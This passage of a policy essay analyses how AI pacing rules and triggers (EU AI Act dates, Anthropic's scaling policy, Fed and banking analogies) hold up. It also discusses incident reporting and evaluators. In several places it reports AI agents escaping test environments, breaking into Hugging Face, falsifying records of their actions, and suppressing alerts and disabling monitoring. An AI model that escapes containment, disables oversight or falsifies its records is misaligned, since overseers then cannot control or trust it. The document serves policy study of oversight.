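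A few politicians have drawn a broader lesson than the need for better cybersecurity. In a letter about the next Senate majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement and creating a select committee on AI. But his letter doesn't mention the break-in, and it also lists jobs, energy bills and water among voters' worries, so it is weak evidence that the incident changed his mind.

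### What would change the estimate

The trend in severity across reported incidents is the most direct evidence about how many warnings to expect. Suppose that a serious incident happens every three months, that the latest did $1 million of damage, and that society could not recover from one that did $100 billion. If each incident is ten times as damaging as the one before, there will be four more warnings before the catastrophe, which will happen after 15 months. If each is a hundred times as damaging, there will be two more warnings, and the catastrophe will happen after nine months.

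The break-in looks more like a jump than a small step. Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving. She was describing its scale, not its damage, which was small. A single jump also doesn't establish a trend. Several intermediate incidents over the next year would make timely warnings look more likely. Researchers would have to use the same definition of an incident throughout, because stricter reporting rules would add many mild cases to the record and make the trend look gentler than it is.

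How quickly companies notice trouble also matters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape from test environments. If a company caught the next escape within an hour instead of eight days, officials could act on much shorter warnings.

Companies' internal figures would help show whether lead time is shrinking. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI finished 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms. If that share keeps rising while models improve at a steady rate, something else is limiting progress, and a five-week lead time is less likely. To check this, Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among human staff, experiments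 and AI labor.

Evidence that models conceal incidents could outweigh all of this. The agents in the July attack falsified some records of their own actions, though only in small ways. If investigators found that a model had hidden a serious incident for months, a year without reported incidents would be much less reassuring, and the case for restrictions that don't depend on a warning would be stronger.

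## Whether schedules and triggers hold once they bind

A restriction that takes effect early enough can still fail if somebody weakens it once it becomes burdensome. The United States has no binding pacing rule, so the best evidence comes from similar rules. The European Union set dates for AI companies, and Anthropic set thresholds for itself. The US Federal Reserve tried both dates and thresholds for interest rates, and American banking law has contained automatic triggers since the early 1990s.

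### The European Union moves its dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts due to start at different times. Many of its requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help border guards check travelers. Companies that sell these systems must document how they work, control the quality of the data and make sure that people can oversee them. The start dates for these requirements test whether legislators keep to a schedule, although the requirements don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists, and a year later to AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

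By mid-2025, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some governments had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled one out, but the Commission proposed a delay four and a half months later.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have replaced the dates with a condition. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, companies would have had six months to comply for the listed uses and 12 months for products. Without that confirmation, the rules would have started on the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. If the Commission had confirmed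 readiness on 1 October 2026, the rules for listed uses would have started on 1 April 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for those uses, because the long-stop date would have come first.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, industry groups disagreed about whether to tie the start of the rules to the standards. An association of small businesses wanted this link, and telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The technology lobby CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates and asked for the two that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start dates. Many NGOs saw no need for a delay.

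Legislators also chose fixed dates. The committees handling the bill wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full chamber backed their position by 569 votes to 45, and national governments also rejected the condition, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the two long-stop dates the actual start dates. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

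The rules therefore start 16 months later than first scheduled for the listed uses and 12 months later for products. Under the Commission's plan, they could have started earlier than that, but not later. Legislators gave up the possible earlier start to give companies dates they could plan around.

The delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A pacing law with a similar exemption would reward companies for rushing models out before it took effect.

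Other dates in the same Act held. The bans on certain practices began on schedule in February 2025, and so did the obligations for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, that August. Guidance for those models was late too, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before companies needed it. A start date seems more likely to hold when little else has to be ready first. A 90-day waiting period would need much less preparation than the high-risk rules did.

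Late standards were the official reason for the delay, but probably not the only one. The Commission was also cutting regulation to help European companies compete, and it estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Better preparation therefore might not have prevented the delay. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would leave plenty of time for similar pressure to postpone.

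### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can change its own rules without winning a vote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the early versions, which were if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky described, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

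Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, the old policy had discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Semafor cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

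Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against helping with chemical and biological weapons, but weakened its promises about the future. For example, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights went from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the pause, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it described as "no hard commitments".

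Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will break. But they also point out that if a leading company had stopped work because it judged the danger too great, governments and rivals would have had strong evidence that it meant what it said. A report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies carrying on would not have the same effect.

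Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close it was to having to pause. It rewrote its promise before it publicly faced a choice between keeping it and breaking it. The episode therefore shows that a company's promise to stop may not last until the company has to keep it, but not what Anthropic would have done at that point. Williams and Freund argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei did so nine months later, when he asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

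### A threshold arrives

The February revision also changed what would happen when AI began to speed up Anthropic's own research. The table compares the versions as Williams and Freund describe them.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier threshold | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Removed |
| What it required | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Nothing |
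| Later threshold | A model could dramatically speed up progress | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| What it required | Safeguards for that level, or a pause | Pursuit of the relevant safety goals, which are not binding |

Anthropic removed the earlier warning and most of the consequences. It had already used the two-years-in-one test to interpret the later threshold, so it did not loosen that definition.

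The speed-up was difficult to measure. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

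In the next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The published report estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of less than 2. An unpublished version, which METR read, was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, but a measurement of this kind is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

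In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought those models might well have crossed the early warning threshold already. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's separate estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The policy instead measures progress against the years 2018 to 2024. Readers could not check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

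According to Constantin, Anthropic said that autumn that it met its threshold. Under version 3.0, this obliged it to pursue its safety goals. By the end of November, besides the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, it had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of its capabilities work. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved the filters that detect misuse.

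This is some evidence for leaving companies discretion, because Anthropic did more than its written rule required. But the company chose these measures afterwards and can reverse them. The old policy was stricter, because it would have required a pause if the safeguards for that level were not in place.

The timing fits Anthropic's own argument about incentives. The company announced that it had reached the threshold only after it had made reaching it much less burdensome. One case cannot prove that the lighter burden led to the announcement, since the models had also become more capable. Drafters of a pacing law still face the same problem, because the more a trigger burdens a company, the less they can rely on that company to report it.

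### Permission to follow a rival down

Even the old promise to pause was conditional, and Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions broadened. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. From the second version on, Anthropic could also loosen them if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger.

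Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the third version, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

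These clauses make each company's rule depend on all the others. Suppose that five companies have one, and that each has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards for a year for reasons of its own. If those chances are independent, the probability that no company gives the others an excuse is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Escape clauses allow companies to relax their standards but do not force them to, so the standards are more likely to hold than if relaxing were automatic. The clauses also have a reasonable purpose, since a careful company that stops alone may achieve little. But in a voluntary policy, the company decides whether its rival's conduct is bad enough to justify using the clause. A law that binds every domestic company removes most of the excuse for relaxing standards, though companies could still point to foreign competitors.

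### The Federal Reserve tries dates, then thresholds

The Federal Reserve is a useful case because it made the same promise as both a schedule and a trigger within three years. By 2011, the Fed had kept its main interest rate near zero since the financial crisis and could hardly cut it further. It could still make longer loans cheaper by convincing investors that the rate would stay low. Leaving aside extra return for risk, the yearly interest on a two-year loan is roughly the average of the short-term rates lenders expect over those years. If they expect 0.25% in the first year and 1.25% in the second, they will ask for about 0.75%. If they believe a promise to keep the rate at 0.25% for both years, they will ask for about 0.25%.

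In August 2011, the Fed announced that it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until at least mid-2013. The economists Eric Swanson and John Williams later found that investors had expected the first increase within about four quarters before the announcement, and expected a much longer wait after it. They also found that from late 2011, interest rates on one-year and two-year government debt reacted much less to economic news. The date therefore gave people something firm to plan around, whatever happened in the meantime, which is what supporters of calendar rules want.

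That firmness also caused a problem. The Fed moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012 and to mid-2015 that September. Each time, investors had to guess whether the Fed was promising more help or had become gloomier about the economy. These messages have opposite effects on a business deciding whether to invest.

On 12 December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) therefore switched from a date to economic conditions. It expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. The Fed had never before publicized such a specific economic objective, according to *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012). It did not intend to change the expected timing, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, still planned to hold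 rates down until at least mid-2015, according to *Fed to Link Interest, Jobless Rates* (Retirement Income Journal, 2012).

The advantage of the new form was that investors could update their expectations themselves. If unemployment fell faster than forecast, they could expect rates to rise sooner without the Fed having to announce anything. The Fed also kept some discretion, because the figures were minimum conditions for an increase and reaching them would not force one. It listed other information it would consider, including further measures of the job market.

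The Fed soon needed that room, because unemployment fell much faster than it had forecast, from just under 8% at the end of 2012 to 6.7% in February 2014. This was partly because some people had stopped looking for work. Unemployment was about to reach the 6.5% threshold, but most of the Fed's policymakers still thought the job market looked weak. In December 2013, they said that they would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, they dropped the threshold and promised to look at a wide range of information instead.

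Expectations then depended more on officials' choice of words. The Fed said its intentions had not changed. But its new chair, Janet Yellen, suggested to reporters that rates might rise about six months after the Fed stopped buying bonds, and short-term market interest rates jumped. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the following month. The Fed did not raise its rate until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

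The Fed rewrote its promise several times, but it never raised rates earlier than any version had led people to expect. Each revision extended the promise or kept it roughly the same, whereas the EU and Anthropic revised their commitments toward fewer restrictions. But the Fed had an easier task, because inflation stayed below its 2% goal for most of the period and it had little reason to break its promise. Nobody learned whether it would have kept rates near zero if prices had been rising at 5% a year while unemployment was still 7%.

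The unemployment threshold failed because the unemployment rate, a good summary of the job market when the Fed chose it, became a worse one within 15 months. AI test scores can lose their meaning just as quickly. The Fed could replace a misleading number at its next meeting, but a number written into a statute would stay in force until Congress changed it.

### Automatic triggers in banking

In 1991 the US Congress wrote a stricter kind of trigger into banking law, called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take particular steps as a bank's capital falls. Congress was responding to the 1980s, when regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many got worse instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

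Capital is what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose money. The table shows the levels that applied in 2008. The first four rows give capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. Regulators also used other capital ratios, and a bank could drop a category by failing any one of them.

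| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% | None |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Regulators must also take stronger measures, such as making it sell shares or replace managers |
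| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally take control within 90 days or justify another course |

This is the closest existing model for committing in advance to a response to an indicator. The steps become gradually harsher, and the last is close to automatic. If a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must investigate why.

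The system survived the 2008 crisis, and regulators closed hundreds of banks over the next few years. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every failed bank that had gone through the process because of falling capital cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

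GAO blamed the choice of indicator. Capital falls late, because a bank may make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses. Suppose that a bank's true capital falls by r percentage points a month and that its accounts are ℓ months behind. When the reported figure reaches a trigger T, the true figure is

T − rℓ.

Suppose the law requires a takeover when a bank's reported capital falls to 2%, but reported capital lags true capital by nine months. If capital is falling by half a percentage point a month, true capital is already −2.5% when the trigger is reached, so the bank owes more than it owns before the law requires anyone to take it over. The trigger would have to be 6.5% to require a takeover when true capital is 2%.

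The law's automatic provisions had worked as written, but regulators had often been too slow when action was left to their initiative. GAO found that they did not consistently act early on other warning signs, such as a heavy concentration of loans in one sector, and recommended that they consider additional triggers that would force earlier action.

Some of the largest bank failures barely set off the triggers. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalized when regulators seized it in September 2008, after customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion in about ten days. The triggers tracked capital, which was the wrong measure during a run. IndyMac, a California lender that failed that July, had stayed just above the threshold for the top category because a senior regulator allowed it to record $18 million from its parent company in an earlier quarter than the one in which it received the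 money. The Treasury's inspector general discovered this during the investigation that the law requires after a costly failure.

An AI threshold would have the same problem with lag. On 5 November, METR published its judgment on Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every four months, the newest models by then could have been finishing tasks about 1.9 times as long. The buffer below a dangerous level therefore has to cover the time assessors take as well as the time needed to build safeguards.

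### What helped the rules last

Legal force helped schedules and triggers hold but did not guarantee that they would. Anthropic changed its promise on its own authority, whereas the EU had to pass a new law, which took eight months and a public vote, won by a wide margin. The number of companies facing the cost at the same time seems to have mattered more. The EU's deadline would have applied to thousands of companies on the same day, so they had a common reason to lobby against it. The banking triggers usually affect one weak bank at a time, and its healthy competitors have no reason to defend it.

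The financial crisis supports this explanation. When many banks came under pressure together, Congress left the triggers in place, but its members pressed the body that sets accounting standards. In April 2009 that body gave banks more freedom in how they valued some assets, which could make a bank's capital look healthier without any change to the thresholds.

A waiting period is most vulnerable when the law starts, because after that each wait delays only one company's model, and rivals may welcome the delay. Legislators could make the start easier by beginning with a short wait, as Anthropic did with 14 days, and writing the increases into the same law. An industry-wide limit after an incident is more vulnerable, because it gives every company a reason to fight it when it takes effect. The emergency powers proposed in several bills would have the same problem if an official used them against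 the whole industry, but less so if an order covered a single model.

Requiring a record when a rule was broken also helped. Bank regulators must justify keeping a critically undercapitalized bank open, and inspectors must look for the cause of an expensive failure. The favor to IndyMac came to light only because inspectors had to investigate the bank's failure. A pacing law could likewise require a regulator to publish its reasons for waiving a restriction, and require an outside inquiry whenever a model that had passed its checks caused serious harm.

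A law that set the type of indicator but let experts update the number would avoid two of the failures above. The Fed could change its figure so easily that no one could call it binding, and bank regulators were left with a measure that GAO had criticized since the 1990s. Under such a law, for example, an agency might be allowed to replace an outdated test within 60 days if it showed that the new test would have caught the same models as the old one.

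### How far finance resembles AI

The history of regulatory delay in banking is relevant to AI because banks and AI companies both know more about their own condition than their regulators do, and both have reasons to present it favorably when they are near a threshold. Officials in both fields also have reasons to hesitate.

AI speed-up is much harder to measure than unemployment or bank capital. Government statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month, and banks calculate capital under detailed accounting rules that auditors have applied for decades. Anthropic's measure of its speed-up relied on internal indicators and staff surveys that even METR found hard to interpret. If bank capital gave warnings too late despite being comparatively easy to measure, an AI threshold based on weaker evidence needs a larger margin.

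The Fed also has no rival that sets American interest rates, and the capital rules apply to every insured bank in the country. But an AI company bound by an American law would still compete with Chinese developers, who might catch up during a restriction. Legislators are therefore more likely to weaken a costly rule for AI than one for banks, unless other countries adopt something similar.

The greatest difference between bank rules and AI pacing rules is how much harm a failure can do. Regulators can close a bank on Friday and often have another bank serving its customers on Monday, while an insurance fund covers the loss. After hundreds of failures, GAO could compare cases and suggest a better trigger. The drafters of a pacing rule meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe may never have that kind of evidence, so they would have to set the trigger early enough the first time.

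## Who decides that a trigger is met, and when restrictions end

Even an early trigger is useless if nobody can establish that a company has reached it. An inspector can apply a calendar rule by checking the date, but applying an incident or indicator trigger requires someone to judge evidence held mostly by the company the rule would restrict. Unless the restriction expires automatically, someone must later judge whether it is safe to lift.

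### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 shows how hard the definition is to write. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
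- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

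*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition, which New York and Illinois share, to the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so only deception could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception. But the break-in injured nobody and cost little, so it was hard to argue that it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. METR later found that agents had falsified some of their records, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the break-in demonstrated that increased risk. California officials decided that the break-in was not reportable.

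Arnold and Llerena object that a company may not know whether an event meets these conditions until somebody has investigated it, and that reports are meant to prompt that investigation. They would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government knows about the risks, for example because a model did something unexpected or a security measure failed. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. A pacing law could likewise require companies to report every escape from a test environment and let a regulator decide which escapes justify a restriction.

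An agency may still be arguing about a broad definition years later, as with the 2022 federal cyber incident law that Khan cites. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. On 10 November, the White House was still reviewing it, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes one reason for the delay, a fear that the proposed definition would flood CISA with minor reports.

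California avoided that delay by putting its definition in the statute, but the definition did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026. Legislators had also weakened the bill before passing it. Late changes limited some incident categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). SB 53 requires a state department to review every year what counts as a frontier model or developer, but not what counts as an incident. A better law might include a definition that applies from the first day and let an agency replace it later.

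Some events are hard to define at any level of detail. The AI Futures Project considered when assessors should say that an irreversible AI takeover has occurred. The death of a billion people would be an unmistakable sign, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign would be that a chief executive could not switch off the company's own data center, but people could argue about whether this had happened.

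Reporting duties also work badly for models whose weights anyone can download. Khan points out that a developer cannot see, and so cannot report, what such a model does on other people's computers.

### Why a company might keep quiet

A report under SB 53 does not restrict the company that files it. If a pacing law attached a restriction to the report, the company would have a reason to conceal the incident.

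Suppose that the restriction would cost a company R, that the fine for concealment is F, and that somebody discovers a concealed incident with probability q. A company that is caught pays the fine and faces the restriction anyway. Reporting is then cheaper than concealment if

R < q(F + R), or F > R(1 − q)/q.

If two extra months of waiting would cost a company $100 million and it has a 20% chance of being caught hiding an incident, the fine must exceed $400 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance of being caught is 80%, a fine just above $25 million is enough. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough only if the chance were above 99%. The law also requires developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less to report incidents, but it sets no fine for those that don't. The calculation overstates the temptation to hide an incident because it leaves out lawsuits, damage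 to the company's reputation and the honesty of its staff. But it shows why better detection can matter more than a heavier fine.

A company can also avoid or delay reporting by monitoring poorly, because SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the July attack. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Legislators could start the reporting period when a competent company would have noticed the problem, but a regulator would then have to judge when that was.

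The law lets the public report incidents too, which helps if there is an outside victim, as there was in July. But if an agent broke into its own developer's computers, nobody outside the company would know. SB 53 also exempts companies' reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether a company reported an incident.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these figures, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report the other cases under SB 53's definition. If regulators heard about only a third of all near misses, and one failure in ten did serious harm, there would be about a 25% chance that the first serious harm would come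 before they heard of any near miss.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used some of its openness against it, citing OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A company that had published nothing would have given him less to cite, but silence has risks too. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, while OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively.

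### Witnesses inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They make it harder for the company to hide an incident because they can see it before the company decides how to describe it. Amodei wants them to report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

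Evaluators are better suited to establishing what happened than to deciding whether to impose a restriction. A company that gives them access voluntarily can withdraw it, and METR has admitted considering whether a harsh report on OpenAI would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Even supervisors with legal powers can be too lenient, as the IndyMac case showed. A law could therefore have evaluators send their findings to the company and a public agency at the same time, and leave the decision to the agency.

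The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to say that their models are safe, and bias is harder to prove in a judgment than in a statement of fact. An evaluator's claim that a model never left its test environment can be checked against network records, but a claim that the escape was "not serious" is an opinion. A trigger based on whether a model escaped is therefore harder to corrupt than one based on how serious the escape was, but it will also catch some harmless escapes.

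Somebody must also choose and pay the evaluators. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would have companies hire government-certified private auditors. Khan thinks private auditors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators might be quicker to set up and more independent, but they would still have to come largely from the companies, because few other people have the expertise. Khan therefore wants rules that keep them away from decisions about former employers and make them wait before returning to industry.

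The people who design the test for an indicator trigger may have more influence than those who run it. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal testing body would develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies and rely on data they supply. Khan argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. The companies would have less influence if the methods were published, outsiders checked them and the agency had the final say.

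Employees may notice problems that evaluators miss, and SB 53 protects some of those who report them. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

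These protections have gaps. An engineer who maintains data centers and sees an escape may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of a violation. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill's protections. If a near miss does not count as a reportable incident, a company that hides it has not broken the reporting rule, so to be protected, an employee who reveals it must have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

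Another remedy is to protect companies that report problems. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine some reports and leave out their names, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. But a regulator cannot restrict a company it cannot identify. It could waive the fine for a company that reports promptly, but it could not safely waive a restriction on a model that may be dangerous. Arnold and Llerena also favor reports at regular intervals, because a company that had to report only when it carried out a risk assessment could avoid reporting by skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

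### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose that companies report 100 incidents in a year and that ten of them come from dangerous faults. A regulator scores each report from 0 to 10 for how alarming it looks and restricts the company if the score reaches a threshold. These invented results show what happens as the threshold moves:

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of restrictions that are justified |
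|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 36 | 20% |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 57% |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 4 catches five more dangers but causes 33 more false alarms. If a missed danger is m times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 36 + m at a threshold of 4, 14 + 3m at 6, and 3 + 6m at 8. The best threshold is therefore 4 if m is above 11, 6 if m is between about 3.7 and 11, and 8 if m is lower.

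Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe will put m far above 11 and choose a threshold of 4. But four out of five restrictions would then turn out to be needless, and Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. If legislators lost patience after a year and raised the threshold to 8, the regulator would miss six dangers a year from then on. Over three years it would miss 13, compared with nine if the threshold had been 6 throughout. A low threshold can therefore catch fewer dangers than a moderate one if legislators later raise it.

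Better evidence helps more than moving the threshold. If investigators could quickly rule out half of the false alarms at a threshold of 4 without dismissing any real dangers, the regulator would still catch nine dangers and would impose 18 needless restrictions. A threshold of 6 without investigators catches seven dangers and imposes 14 needless restrictions. This is a reason to pay for investigators even if a law already has a precise trigger.

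There is also a case for announcing the threshold and sticking to it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies may likewise be less willing to hold back if each has to guess what the regulator will tolerate and what its rivals will do.

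### Gaming a trigger from both sides

Companies can also use a published threshold to work out what to avoid. Under SB 53, the $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident. If a model carried out two linked attacks that each destroyed $600 million of property, its developer could argue that neither met the threshold. A company could also describe more of its tests as designed to provoke deception, since SB 53 does not count deception during such tests. Regulators could limit both tactics by adding up the damage from events with a common cause and requiring companies to register the purpose of each test before it begins.

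Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that somebody could deliberately cause incidents to keep a limit from being relaxed. A country outside the agreement might do so to hold back its rivals, and an opponent of AI might do so on principle. This would be easiest if the restriction ended only after a set time without incidents. If that time were 24 months, one staged incident every 23 months could keep the restriction in place forever.

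Regulators would lose much of the record if they ignored incidents that outsiders caused on purpose. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them, or 57%, to malicious actors. Many restrictions are meant to prevent this kind of misuse. It would be more useful to ask whether the attacker got past a safeguard that should have worked. If so, the weakness is real whatever the attacker's motive, and the company should fix it. If the attacker only used a model in a way that no safeguard was supposed to prevent, the incident provides little evidence about whether the restriction is still needed. Looking at the rate of incidents, instead of restarting the waiting period after each one, would also reduce the effect of a single staged incident.

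### Expiry dates and exit conditions

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date, even if nobody has shown that AI has become safe. This makes a law easier to pass and helps keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent, which some opponents of a pause warned about in 2023. But the restriction may lapse before AI is safe enough without it.

Laws can lapse even when the companies they affect support them. In 2015 Congress passed a ten-year law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January. Infrastructure operators were still asking for a ten-year renewal a year later, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. A law that companies wanted to expire would be harder to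 renew. A two-year pacing law that the country needed for ten years would have to be renewed four times. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

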